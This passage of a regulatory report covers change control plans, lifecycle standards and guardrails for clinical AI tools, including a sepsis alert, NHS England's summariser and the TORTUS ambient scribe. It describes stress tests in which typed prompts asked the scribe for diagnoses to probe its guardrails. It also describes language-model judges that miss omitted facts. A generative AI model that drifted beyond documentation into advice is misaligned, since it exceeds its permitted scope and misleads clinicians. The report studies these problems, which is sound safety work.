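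A plan is also useful only if the original range is narrow, because a manufacturer that already offers thresholds from 0 to 100 has no reason to propose tests to support a threshold of 80. If FDA capped the selectable threshold at 70 during the original review, it could offer a plan as the way to raise that cap. The company would avoid a second 510(k), and hospitals would get the wider range only if evidence supported it.

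### A specimen entry for the sepsis alert

The entry below shows what such a plan might include for the version of the alert whose settings screen stops at 70. The numbers are illustrative, and a real manufacturer would have to justify each one clinically.

| Item | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Change | Permit an alert threshold above 70, up to 80, at a hospital that passes the test below |
| Reason | Where sepsis is rarer than at the original test sites, a larger share of alerts are false |
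| Type | Manual and local, at most once every six months per hospital |
| Unchanged | The model, its inputs, the minimum age of 18 and the confirmation step |
| Data | Stored scores from the hospital's recent adult encounters, at least 300 of them with sepsis. Clinicians who cannot see the scores decide which patients had sepsis |
| Procedure | The hospital proposes one threshold before the manufacturer analyzes these data |
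| Acceptance criteria | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 70%. Alerts fall by at least a quarter compared with a threshold of 70. Median warning time falls by no more than 30 minutes |
| Failure | The hospital's limit stays at 70, and the manufacturer records the result |
| Follow-up | The manufacturer repeats the test on new patients after six months and restores the limit of 70 if the hospital fails |
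| Notice | Every clinician who receives the alerts learns the new threshold and its measured sensitivity |

To pass on sensitivity with exactly 300 sepsis cases, the alert has to catch 226 of them, or about 75%. This calculation uses the Wilson confidence interval, and the margin above 70% allows for chance. With only 100 cases, chance plays a larger part, so the alert would have to catch 79%.

Collecting 300 cases is the main obstacle. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a hospital needs records from 15,000 encounters, which would take three years to collect at a hospital with 5,000 adult encounters a year. Smaller hospitals could pool their data, but the result would be less informative about each of them. A manufacturer might reasonably let a small hospital qualify with fewer cases if it meets the higher pass mark that a smaller sample requires.

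The hospital proposes its threshold before the analysis so that it cannot try every value from 71 to 80 and choose one that performs best by chance. The entry also leaves the confirmation step on, because the test cannot show what would happen without it.

### How many devices have plans?

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,400 AI devices that FDA has authorized. That total includes devices with and without a change control plan, so it is only an upper limit on the number that have one. A more exact count would require reading the public summaries, where FDA recommends that companies describe their planned changes, tests and performance requirements.

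FDA said in December 2024 that most of the submissions it had reviewed that included a change control plan were for machine-learning devices. Companies also use these plans for rule-based dosing software, as UpDoc and Glucommander show, but two products are too few to tell how common this is.

### AEGIS, a set of automatic decision rules

Afdideh and colleagues argue that regulators have told manufacturers what a plan must achieve but not which measurements should trigger or stop a change. Their proposal, AEGIS, turns a plan into rules that software applies each time a company has a new version of its model. They designed it for FDA plans and for the EU AI Act's provision on predetermined changes.

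AEGIS uses three sets of data. The company retrains the model on the first, which grows over time. The second, the "golden" dataset, never changes and is never used for training, so every version is tested on the same data. The third contains recent cases, which show whether patients or records have changed. After testing and expert review, these cases are added to the training data for the next round.

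The software then makes a decision about the new version and, separately, checks the model that hospitals are already using.

| Output | Main conditions, simplified |
|---|---|
| Reject | Performance or any safety measure is below its minimum |
| Clinical review | Performance is only just above the minimum, or too far below a fixed reference |
| Conditional approval | Recent data have shifted slightly, or fairness and related measures raise a concern |
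| Approve | The new version is close to the reference or better, no worse than the previous version, and free of the concerns above |
| Alarm | The model already in use is performing poorly, or recent data have shifted substantially |

One failure is enough to reject a version, whereas approval requires every check to succeed.

The researchers tried the rules on a sepsis model using public data on 20,336 patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of them in the golden dataset. They ran 11 rounds of updates, numbered 0 to 10, and AEGIS approved eight versions. It gave conditional approval in round 6, after a slight shift in the data, and flagged the round 7 version for clinical review because performance fell too far below the reference. In round 10 it rejected a version whose sensitivity was 42.8%, against a minimum of 65%.

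It also raised two alarms about the model in use. A sound replacement was available in round 8 but not in round 10, when both the old and the new version were unsuitable. A hospital in that position might have to return to an earlier version or turn the alert off. Delegates at the MHRA workshop wanted plans to define when this happens, but pointed out that going back to working without software can be difficult once staffing and routines depend on it.

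The trial shows that software can apply such rules consistently. But it was a simulation with illustrative thresholds, so it does not show that the 65% minimum was right or that doctors would have agreed with the eight approvals.

The same approach could check a hospital's proposed sepsis threshold before the software unlocks it, but the rule that sensitivity be no worse than before would have to change, because it would block any higher threshold that missed even one more case. The specimen entry therefore uses a fixed minimum sensitivity. This allows some loss of sensitivity, so someone has to decide in advance how much is acceptable.

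Eye2Gene, a tool that detects inherited eye disease from retinal scans, shows how loose the limits in a change control plan can be. Its developers took part in AI Airlock, an MHRA program that tests how regulation works for new AI products. One of their models had been 93% accurate in testing, but they proposed a plan that would accept anything from 70% to 98%, so a change could have lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points and still complied. Workshop participants judged the plan insufficiently developed, particularly its criteria for making decisions.

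### Safe Summarisation: a plan for a language model

NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool was another AI Airlock case. It uses a large language model to draft a summary of a patient's hospital stay. The model first pulls quotations from the clinical notes, then turns them into a four-section summary. A clinician can accept each section, send it for editing or have it rewritten from scratch.

The plan covers changes to prompts, the reference material available to the model, the underlying foundation model, and monitoring. Prompt changes include updates to guardrail prompts, and monitoring changes include planned increases or decreases in human oversight during testing or audits. The plan therefore directly covers several safeguards, although NHS England, rather than individual clinicians, controls them.

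MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a framework in which each kind of change has its own trigger, evidence requirements and human sign-off. The framework blocks a proposed change unless it passes its checks and meets every threshold. It uses the same measures, such as how often the model invents facts, to approve changes and to monitor the tool afterward.

NHS England tested the plan on synthetic clinical notes. In one test, it replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It expected the summaries to improve significantly in completeness and groundedness (how faithfully they reflect the notes), with no measure becoming significantly worse. The newer model's summaries were more complete and concise but less readable, and no other measure, including groundedness, changed significantly.

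On a strict reading, the swap failed because readability fell and groundedness did not improve. Improving groundedness may have been impossible, since it stayed at its maximum score when the team ran one set of notes through the tool 500 times. NHS England still concluded that a plan might be able to manage such swaps, and that people must interpret any change in the scores.

There is a good case for human judgment here, because a clinician might trade some readability for completeness. But a criterion does not bind a team that can decide, after seeing the results, that failing to meet it does not matter. The plan would be stronger if it specified beforehand which measures may fall, by how much and in exchange for what. For a sepsis threshold, the plan needs to specify the acceptable trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

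In a second test, the team added a sentence telling the model to write as a senior consultant, and completeness rose. Telling it to write as an administrative assistant without medical training improved readability. The team had predicted both results, which suggests that a plan can anticipate the effects of some prompt changes. The team had also expected the consultant version to be more concise, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

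The measurements were less reliable than these results suggest. Another language model, which the team had not calibrated against clinicians, scored the summaries. In the 500 repeated runs, its completeness scores varied widely even though the notes were the same. The team therefore used a second method based on 49 questions from clinicians. A language model answers each question from the original notes and again from the summary, and software compares the answers. If the notes contain an answer and the summary does not, the summary scores zero for that question.

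Testing for drift, meaning a change in the tool's data or performance over time, was even harder. The team introduced an invented disease halfway through a four-week period, and the measures did not detect it. The model could infer enough from the surrounding symptoms to write a plausible summary, and the judge knew no more about the disease than the model did. Completeness fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes.

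The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* states that the work used no patient data for training or testing. The work also did not involve clinicians working under time pressure or span several hospitals. NHS England calls the framework plausible and internally consistent but unproven in live conditions.

The plan may also have no legal effect for this product. NHS England intends to self-certify the tool in the lowest risk class, and draft UK legislation on such plans excludes that class.

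### DeepX: removing clinician confirmation in stages

DeepX Health's software analyzes magnified images of skin lesions and helps decide which patients need a referral for suspected cancer. A clinician may review and confirm its output before anyone acts on it. DeepX asked whether a change control plan could let the company reduce or remove this confirmation in stages, provided it met agreed evidence requirements at each stage.

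This change resembles switching off confirmation on the sepsis alert, except that the manufacturer would do it openly and with evidence. DeepX called it a small workflow change because the model and stated purpose would stay the same. MHRA pointed out that such a change could still alter the device's risk profile, its risk class and the assumptions behind its original assessment.

Delegates at the workshop did not settle the question. They worked from slides and example data, without a live system. They agreed that any change that raises the risk class should require formal reassessment, and thought reducing oversight was more likely to count as significant. They did not agree on how to classify such a change.

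There is a reasonable argument for removing clinician confirmation in stages. Clinicians could first confirm every result, then only referrals and a random tenth of the others. At each stage, the company could compare the software's answers with the clinicians' and stop the removal if serious disagreements became common. Patients would be safer this way than if a hospital suddenly turned confirmation off at night.

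The company learns about the software's mistakes through clinicians' confirmation of its results, so it sees fewer mistakes as clinicians check fewer results. After the last stage, it sees almost none until a missed cancer comes to light. Earlier results may not predict how the software performs once confirmation ends, because clinicians may have corrected errors without recording them. MHRA also reports that users tend to scrutinize a reliable tool less over time, so high agreement between clinicians and the software in later stages could partly reflect less careful checking. A plan could more easily cover a limited reduction in confirmation that keeps random checks permanently than the complete removal of confirmation.

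### Can anyone specify a generative system in advance?

The obvious objection to change control plans for generative tools is that FDA asks for specific, testable changes, and nobody can list next year's prompts or the resulting text. A slight change in wording can matter clinically, as when a summary turns a "likely" diagnosis into a "confirmed" one. Companies also depend on outside suppliers that update or retire models on their own schedules. Delegates at the MHRA workshop added that the same input can produce different outputs, so a company cannot simply check that a new version gives the same answers as the old one.

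International guidance does not yet settle whether a change control plan can cover settings that users control. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, has drafted principles for change control plans. The MHRA considers these a conceptual basis for planning and testing changes, but says they lack the operational detail that AI devices need. NHS England found the MHRA and IMDRF guidance too general for language models, with no thresholds for acceptable performance and no classification of invented facts.

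Supporters of plans can reply that a company can specify the purpose of a change, the parts of the system it may alter and the test it must pass, without specifying the exact words. Safe Summarisation's plan works this way, and repeated runs can show how much the output varies. The workshop's delegates thought that plans could probably handle well-documented prompt refinements within set performance limits. They expected new versions of a foundation model to fall outside a plan in most cases, although NHS England's plan includes them.

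This reply depends on the quality of the test. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on AI judges to choose prompts or train models. If a judge overlooks a type of error, picking the highest-scoring prompt can make that error more common. They cite research in which judges of eight designs were little better than chance at detecting the removal of a fact from a clinical note. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to the judge, but it also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

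Their remedy is to compare the new version with the old one on a sealed set of cases not used in development. The assessors should be independent and not know which version they are reading or how the judge scored it. This fits easily into a modification protocol, since FDA already expects separate test data and criteria set in advance. Safe Summarisation's 49 questions are a step in that direction, because checking facts one at a time partly restored judges' ability to notice omissions. But a language model still answers the questions, so it could miss the same things the summarizer does.

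The objection is therefore strong against a plan that relies only on an AI judge, and much weaker against one that requires blinded clinical review. Such review takes clinicians' time at every significant change, which offsets some of the time the company saves by not filing a new submission. A company can reduce the time review takes by limiting what the generative part of its product decides, as UpDoc's plan does by requiring deterministic dosing.

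## What do lifecycle standards ask of a safeguard that can be turned off?

A change control plan covers only the changes a manufacturer has listed in it, while lifecycle standards cover how a company designs, tests and maintains every device it sells. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the main ones. Most are voluntary, but regulators accept them as a way to show that a company has met its legal duties. One has been part of US regulation since February 2026.

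| Standard | Subject | Who applies it | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Managing a device's risks | Manufacturer | 2019 |
| IEC 62304 | Developing and maintaining software | Manufacturer | 2006, amended in 2015 |
| IEC 62366-1 | Preventing dangerous errors by users | Manufacturer | 2015, amended in 2020 |
| ISO 13485 | Quality management | Manufacturer | 2016 |
| IEC 80001-1 | Managing the risks of connected devices and software in use | Deployer | 2021 |

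The invented sepsis alert has a confirmation step that an administrator can switch off. This step shows how these standards apply to a safety setting.

### ISO 14971: judging the remaining risk

ISO 14971 describes how a manufacturer finds a device's hazards, estimates and controls the risks, and monitors whether the controls work. It covers every phase of a device's life (ISO, 2019), and ISO confirmed it without changes in March 2025.

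The manufacturer first decides how much risk it will accept and writes these criteria into its plan before it has any results. Van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that setting the criteria early makes the later judgment more objective. Each company sets its own criteria, taking account of regulations and other standards, so two companies could judge the same off switch differently.

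Next, the manufacturer documents the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour," and it can be deliberate. A short-staffed night team will predictably want to skip a slow step, so the manufacturer has to consider that they might, even if its manual forbids it.

Turning off a safeguard may not be misuse, because IEC 62366-1 counts users' adjustments as normal use if they follow the instructions. If the manual explains how to turn off the alert's confirmation step and does not restrict when, a hospital that turns it off is using the alert normally. The manufacturer then has to assess the alert as thoroughly with the step off as with it on.

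The standard ranks risk controls in the same order as FDA, with safe design first and warnings last, as Trevino describes. A confirmation step that cannot be turned off comes close to an inherently safe design, because the software cannot place an order by itself. Adding the switch moves the step down the ranking to a protective measure, which works only while someone leaves it on. If the company relies on a warning not to turn it off, patients are protected only when administrators read and follow the warning. FDA cautions in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

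The worked example with 10,000 patients can show how much the final judgment depends on the step. Suppose that one unneeded antibiotic course in 1,000 causes a life-threatening allergic reaction, and that the manufacturer accepts at most one such reaction from unneeded treatment per 50,000 patients.

| Threshold | Confirmation step | Unneeded courses | Expected rate of severe reactions | Within the limit? |
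|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | On | 98 | 1 in 102,000 patients | Yes |
| Lower | Off | 980 | 1 in 10,200 patients | No |
| Higher | Off | 294 | 1 in 34,000 patients | No |

The manufacturer also has to verify that each control is in place and works. The company can test the software to confirm that orders wait until a clinician accepts them, but it needs evidence from clinicians to confirm that they reject nine in ten false alarms, as the example assumes. If they reject only half, the rate of severe reactions at the lower threshold is about 1 in 20,400 even with the step on, and the alert fails the company's criterion.

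Safety controls can also create risks, and the table of contents of Danish Standards' *DS/EN ISO 14971:2019* (2020) lists a clause on such risks. For example, a confirmation step can delay antibiotics for a patient with sepsis. A manufacturer might therefore have a sound medical reason to let users turn the step off, but it would have to weigh the benefit of faster treatment against the extra reactions.

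ISO 14971 does not forbid controls that users can disable. But residual risk, the risk that remains after the manufacturer has applied its controls, changes when a user turns one of them off. If the manufacturer has accepted the risk only with confirmation on, its risk management file does not support a device that lets users turn confirmation off. The manufacturer could remove the switch or produce evidence that the alert is acceptably safe without confirmation. It could also narrow what the switch does, for example by letting the software order blood cultures automatically while antibiotics still wait for a doctor. This would remove most of the delay in testing without adding unneeded antibiotic courses.

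### IEC 62304: controlling the software

IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of device software. The manufacturer assigns the software to a safety class based on the harm it could contribute to. Class A software poses no unacceptable risk, class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and class C software could contribute to a serious injury or death. The higher classes require more design documentation and testing. To choose the class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, notes that companies tend to overlook that this assumption applies only to choosing the class.

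The manufacturer can take account of risk controls outside the software, such as a hospital procedure, when it chooses a component's safety class. Suppose it puts the component that drafts orders in a lower class than the one that detects sepsis, because a doctor always reviews the drafts. If it adds a setting that lets users turn that review off, it can no longer justify the lower class. It would have to develop the ordering component as class C software, since a wrong antibiotic order could kill a patient with a severe allergy.

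The standard also requires configuration management, which mainly covers the versions of the software's components, not the values a hospital enters. To add the confirmation switch, the developer must approve a change request, make the change, verify it, and check whether it interferes with existing risk controls, which it does. When a hospital later uses the switch, the code stays the same, so there is no change request.

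Third-party components can change a setting without anyone intending it. Suppose the alert stores its settings in another company's database and treats a blank entry for confirmation as "on." If a database update fills blank entries with zero, which the alert reads as "off," the confirmation step could disappear at every hospital that had never changed the setting. To address this kind of risk, IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to identify such components, specify what it needs from them and, for higher-risk software, review their published faults.

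According to IEC, the standard does not cover validation or final release of a device, even one that consists entirely of software. A company could therefore follow the standard without learning how patients fare when confirmation is turned off.

A revision is under way but years from completion. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the start of 2022. The current working group received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and planned a second committee draft for the summer of 2026. The Johner Institute does not expect a final draft before 2028 and thinks publication may come in 2029, while IEC forecasts October 2028. Manufacturers still work from the 2006 text and its 2015 amendment, although some trade articles describe the second edition as if it already existed.

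NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) says the 2025 draft would have replaced the three safety classes with two levels and extended the standard to other health software. The software vendor IntuitionLabs reports that the July 2026 working draft puts its advice on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. If that doesn't change, the revision is unlikely to give manufacturers a new AI-specific duty for safety settings that hospitals can adjust.

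### IEC 62366-1: do users understand the switch?

IEC 62366-1 covers usability, meaning how a device's design affects the errors people make with it. The manufacturer describes the users and their surroundings, identifies situations where an error could cause harm, and tests early designs. The manufacturer then checks the finished design with representative users.

The confirmation switch affects administrators and doctors, who may never meet. Administrators need to understand what the switch does. One who sees the label "Show order confirmation" might think turning it off only hides a pop-up window, when it also lets the software place orders. Doctors need to know whether the step is on. A doctor who usually works on a ward with confirmation may leave a draft unopened on another ward, assuming nothing will happen until someone accepts it.

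The manufacturer could test for both problems. It could ask administrators to turn off the pop-up window without permitting automatic orders, then show doctors several patients' screens and ask which orders the software had already placed. If many doctors answered wrongly, the manufacturer would need to change the design, since a longer manual is unlikely to help a tired doctor.

The standard distinguishes such errors from abnormal use, a deliberate violation that the manufacturer cannot reasonably prevent through the user interface. A hospital that writes a script to accept every order is probably engaging in abnormal use. Van Vroonhoven notes that the manufacturer must still consider other ways to control the risk, such as making the software reject any acceptance that isn't from a logged-in clinician. Using the switch is much harder to dismiss as abnormal use, because the manufacturer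 supplied it.

As with UpDoc's insulin software, usability tests cannot show what happens to patients after an administrator uses the switch.

### ISO 13485 and the US quality regulation

ISO 13485 sets requirements for a company's quality management system, the procedures and records it uses to control design, production and complaints. FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2, 2026, incorporates the 2016 edition into US law. According to Med Device Online's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs*, the standard's clause on design and development now largely replaces FDA's old design rules, and FDA regards compliance with ISO 14971 as a primary way to meet the regulation's risk management requirements.

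Adding the confirmation switch is a design change. The manufacturer has to assess how the change affects safety, performance, usability and intended use, then review, verify and approve it before release. The manufacturer may also need to validate it. The old regulation required much the same, and FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar overall.

The records go into the company's design and device files, which describe a type of device rather than each hospital's installation. These files would therefore show that the manufacturer added the switch and why, but they need not show when a particular hospital used it. The manufacturer might learn of that only through a complaint or a support call.

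The new regulation lets FDA inspectors examine internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rules exempted from routine inspection. If an internal audit shows that a third of customers have turned confirmation off, an inspector could ask what the company did about it.

A reviewer of the original 510(k) might not see any of these records, because FDA generally does not assess compliance with the quality regulation at that stage. That could change for some devices, because FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists draft guidance on quality system information for certain premarket reviews as a high priority.

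### Guidance written for AI

The general standards contain little about learned models, so other documents adapt them. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, publishes CR34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to AI and machine learning. FDA recognizes the guide and recommends it in the draft guidance. Participants in a February 2025 workshop on language models found ISO 14971 and the British version of the AAMI guide useful but wanted more AI-specific advice, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. They saw the human user as a major part of risk mitigation and had less confidence in risk management when automation removed that person. They were discussing facts invented by language models, but their concern applies equally when the user is a doctor checking drafted orders.

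FDA's draft guidance deals with settings most directly. It recommends that the manufacturer describe the following points for each element users can configure. The answers for the sepsis alert are invented.

| What to describe | Possible answer for the confirmation switch |
|---|---|
| The options | On or off, with a schedule by hour |
| Who decides, and with what training | A named administrator trained on the risks of automatic orders |
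| The level at which the choice applies | One ward |
| How users know the current choice | Each order reads "Placed without review" or "Waiting for review" |
| The effect on users' decisions | Doctors may check an order less carefully once the software has placed it |

The draft also recommends labeling that explains when each configuration is appropriate. Where users can choose an operating point, such as an alert threshold, the labeling should give the device's performance at each point, by patient group where applicable. It should explain how the people using the device can tell which point is active. This would help the nurse who does not know that an administrator has raised the threshold to 80.

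These recommendations suit a threshold better than a confirmation step, because turning off confirmation does not change the model's sensitivity or specificity. The draft's advice on testing is more applicable to a confirmation step. It distinguishes testing a model alone from testing the people and the device as a team. The relevant result is how many wrong orders get past the software and the doctor together when confirmation is on, and how many the software makes alone when it is off. A manufacturer that measured only the team's results would have no direct evidence for the "off" position.

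The draft recommends recording the version or state of the device for each patient in a validation study and considering device configurations in the subgroup analysis. Its recommendations for monitoring after sale are less specific about settings. The list of possible causes of declining performance includes changes in patients, input data and users' behavior, but not changes in settings. A manufacturer could count a switch to automatic ordering as a change in users' behavior, but the draft does not tell it to. FDA also generally does not require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k), unless the plan is a special control for that type of device.

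None of this is in force. FDA published the draft on January 7, 2025, and had received 48 comments when the comment period closed that April, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. Some commenters questioned whether it should cover every kind of AI. According to McCarty (2025), *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, two large trade associations called the draft at least partly redundant with existing guidance. Their criticism is fair for technical documentation, since FDA's 2023 software guidance already covers ranges, limits and defaults. But the draft goes further than that guidance on who chooses a setting and how others can see the choice, which are the details that matter most for a safeguard that someone can turn off.

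FDA had not finalized the draft by July 2026, having placed the final version on its lower-priority list for that fiscal year.

### IEC 80001: the hospital's part

The IEC 80001 family applies to the organization that uses a device. The first edition of IEC 80001-1, published in 2010, covered hospital computer networks that include medical devices. The 2021 edition also covers connected health software. Both editions call for the organization to manage risks to safety, effectiveness and security while it installs and uses these products.

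Under the 2010 edition, the hospital's leadership appoints a risk manager for the network. The hospital, device manufacturers and technology suppliers can sign a responsibility agreement that records who does what and what information each must provide. Before changing the network, the hospital assesses the risk, approves the change and plans how to monitor the result. It also keeps a record of the current configuration.

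A hospital that applied this process to the sepsis alert would treat turning off the confirmation step as a change, so a technician could not do it alone. The risk manager would ask the manufacturer what the step protects against, consult the night doctors, and decide whether another check could replace it, such as a pharmacist's review before a nurse gives the antibiotic.

This handover works only if the manufacturer and the hospital give each other the information they need. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to tell users about significant remaining risks, but not to hand over its whole risk file. A manual might mention "a risk of inappropriate treatment" without explaining that the company had assumed a doctor would reject nine in ten false alarms when it calculated that risk. The hospital would then not know how much the safety case depended on confirmation, and the manufacturer would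 not know that the hospital had turned it off.

IEC 80001-1 is also voluntary for US hospitals, and FDA's quality regulation does not apply to a hospital that only uses a device. A small hospital may have nobody with the time or training to act as risk manager. England's health service, by contrast, requires organizations that deploy health software to follow clinical risk management standards.

### Must the manufacturer know which settings are in use?

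A manufacturer that follows these standards has to justify the confirmation switch, control its risks, test whether users understand it and document the decision. An auditor or inspector can check whether it has done so. But none of the standards clearly requires the manufacturer to find out which hospitals have turned the confirmation step off.

ISO 14971 arguably implies a duty to know where a safeguard is turned on. Manufacturers must collect and review information after sale, which includes monitoring whether risk controls are effective. A confirmation step has no effect where it is turned off, so a manufacturer that accepted a risk because of that step can hardly monitor the control without knowing where it is on.

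The weakness of this argument is that the standard largely lets the manufacturer choose the method. A company could review complaints, injury reports and published studies, find nothing about the switch and reasonably claim to have met the requirement. Complaints are a poor way to detect this problem, because a hospital that turned off a tiresome step is probably satisfied. Doctors may also attribute an allergic reaction to the antibiotic and never ask why the software ordered it.

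Collecting the settings would be technically simple. The alert could send the manufacturer a monthly list of each ward's threshold and whether confirmation was on, with no patient data. *ClinGuard*, a proposed governance framework, goes further within a single hospital by keeping a version history for each threshold, rejecting values outside a declared range and recording every decision the software makes. Its developers have not used it in live care, and the lifecycle standards do not require anything so detailed.

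The main obstacles to sharing data about safeguard settings are legal and commercial. A hospital may not want the manufacturer to see how it runs its wards, particularly if the data could later appear in a lawsuit. The manufacturer may also be reluctant, because if it learns that half its customers have turned off a safeguard, it has to decide whether its risk judgment still holds. A contract could settle who receives the data and what they must do with it, but the parties would have to negotiate those terms themselves.

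## What changes when the settings are prompts and guardrails?

When a hospital raises a sepsis threshold, anyone with the stored scores can work out which patients the change affects, but nobody can list in advance which outputs will differ when a hospital edits a language model's instructions. Regulators have little evidence about settings of this kind. Some of the most useful evidence comes from the maker of a British note-taking tool, which ran the tool with its guardrails on and off.

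### How a generative clinical tool is assembled

Most generative clinical tools start with a foundation model, which an outside supplier has usually trained for many purposes. The manufacturer adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every request. Many tools also retrieve documents, such as a treatment guideline or the patient's earlier notes, and add them to the request. Filters screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a checking step may compare the output with its sources.

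TORTUS, from the British company TORTUS AI, is an ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. MHRA published the company's account of how it works:

1. A speech-to-text engine turns the consultation into a transcript.
2. The clinician can type extra information into a context box. A filter called the Context Guardrail looks for instructions outside the tool's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan.
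3. A language model drafts a note from the transcript and the typed context.
4. A checking step called The Shell looks for statements that neither source supports. It removes or rewrites them, then checks the new wording.
5. The tool fits the result to a template, and the clinician must review it before adding it to the patient's record.

Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes a US device, Unpacked, with similar layers. The device checks each patient's message, builds a constrained prompt for a replaceable foundation model, and checks the reply before speaking it, while a clinician supervises. Innolitics believes Unpacked is the first generative device doing substantial clinical work on the US market. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so either Unpacked arrived later or the two sources count such devices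 differently.

Several parties can change a tool built this way, although the details vary by product.

| Part | Who can typically change it | Example of a loosened version |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Its supplier, or the manufacturer by switching models | A new version refuses fewer requests for a diagnosis |
| System prompt | The manufacturer, and the hospital if the product allows it | Someone deletes "do not suggest treatment" |
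| Retrieved documents | The manufacturer or the hospital | The tool starts searching unreviewed local protocols |
| Filters and checking steps | The manufacturer, and the hospital if the product allows it | An administrator turns off the check for unsupported statements |
| Templates and typed context | The hospital or the clinician | A new template has a heading for "likely diagnosis" |

TORTUS customers control the last row. Users and health services can customize note templates, and the company says hundreds of types are in use. Clinicians decide what to type into the context box. The company describes the Context Guardrail and The Shell as its own safety mechanisms, not as options for customers.

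A template can work as a prompt, even if it looks like formatting. If it has a heading for a treatment plan and the doctor never mentioned one, the model may fill in a plan of its own. A hospital could therefore push a scribe toward giving advice without changing anything labeled as a safety setting.

### The TORTUS tests

TORTUS AI joined MHRA's AI Airlock program to measure how often its notes strayed from documentation toward content that could influence care. The company called this scope drift. MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but TORTUS AI ran all the tests and analyzed the results itself.

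To measure drift, the company's software split each note into chunks and flagged those that the consultation did not support. A separate language model, GPT-5.2, then assessed whether each flagged chunk could lead to a diagnosis, change a prescription or otherwise affect a clinical decision. A note counted as drifting if at least one of its flagged chunks could do so.

In the virtual tests, the company added a typed prompt to each simulated consultation, and some of these prompts openly asked for a diagnosis and treatment plan. In the real-world tests, a "shadow" system reran live consultations without storing the data or changing the note the clinician received. In both sets of tests, the company compared all four combinations of its two safeguards. The statistical analysis of drift used samples of 100 virtual and 580 real consultations.

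| The Shell | Context Guardrail | Virtual notes with drift | Real-world notes with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 56% | 39% |
| Off | On | 42% | 30% |
| On | Off | 13% | 17% |
| On | On | 10% | 20% |

In its programme report, revised in July 2026, MHRA describes the 39% and 20% as the rates without and with active guardrails. The company's fuller results show that The Shell accounts for the improvement. It significantly reduced drift in both the virtual tests and real use, while the Context Guardrail did so only in the virtual tests. In real use, the rate was slightly lower with The Shell alone than with both safeguards on.

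The table seems to show that the Context Guardrail on its own cut real-world drift from 39% to 30%, but the 30% may be a misprint. A yes-or-no measure with a rate of 30% has a standard deviation of 0.46. The company reports 0.49, which fits a rate of about 40%. The average share of drifting text per note also barely changed, from 2.9% to 2.8%.

MHRA says the results differed because real users were not trying to manipulate the tool. A simpler reason is that the Context Guardrail screens only what clinicians type into the context box, and they left it empty in 85% of the real consultations. The company separately analyzed 87 consultations with typed context and again found no effect, but 87 is too few to test a safeguard against rare misuse. If one typed entry in 500 asked for something out of scope, there would be an 84% chance that a sample of 87 contained none.

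An administrator who saw only the real-world results might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the Context Guardrail does nothing and ask the company to remove it. The virtual tests show what would then happen if a clinician asked the scribe for a diagnosis.

### What the 39% means

The figure is the share of notes, 39%, that contained at least one unsupported statement that a language model classified as able to influence care. One flagged statement was that a patient had no known asbestos exposure at work, which could make a doctor less likely to consider a work-related lung disease. Another recorded advice to seek help if symptoms worsened, which nobody had given. Both are errors in the record rather than recommendations to the doctor, so the figure does not mean that 39% of notes gave medical advice.

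Most of the drift was this indirect kind. In the virtual tests with both safeguards on, 0.3% of notes had drift related to a diagnosis and 1% had drift related to a prescription. The company reports 12% for the remaining category, "other," which cannot be right if only 10% of notes drifted, but the ranking of the three categories is probably correct.

The measure also does not count omissions, such as a missing allergy. Because it treats typed context as a source, text that repeats a clinician's typed guess at a diagnosis would be classed as supported. The company found less drift in notes with typed context, and acknowledges that this extra source probably explains the difference.

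No one outside the company has confirmed the grading. MHRA concluded from the Airlock cases that a language-model judge is not enough on its own. Since TORTUS does not routinely keep transcripts or notes, doctors could not easily regrade the same consultations. The comparison between settings is more trustworthy than the rates, because the same judge graded every version of each note. If the judge was too strict, it was probably too strict both with The Shell on and with it off.

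The study did not test the effect of templates. The company left them out because including hundreds of types would have required a huge sample, but it names template choice as one likely reason accuracy varied so much between notes. The figures therefore show what happens when the manufacturer turns its safeguards off, but provide little evidence about the effect of a hospital writing a bad template.

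### Can a loosened guardrail move a tool into a higher class?

TORTUS is already a medical device in Britain. The company certified it in the lowest risk class, Class I, on the grounds that it documents care and does not replace clinical decisions. The company argues that drift can bring the scribe within the scope of the next class, IIa, and that classifying such tools by intended purpose alone may not be enough.

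The case study's regulatory summary treats errors, such as invented facts and unjustified inferences, as safety risks that the manufacturer should control and monitor. An output that the manufacturer designed to support clinical decisions, however, may extend the device's intended purpose and raise its class. This distinction is sensible, because if errors alone could change a device's class, a dictation tool that misheard a drug name would be classed as a prescribing tool.

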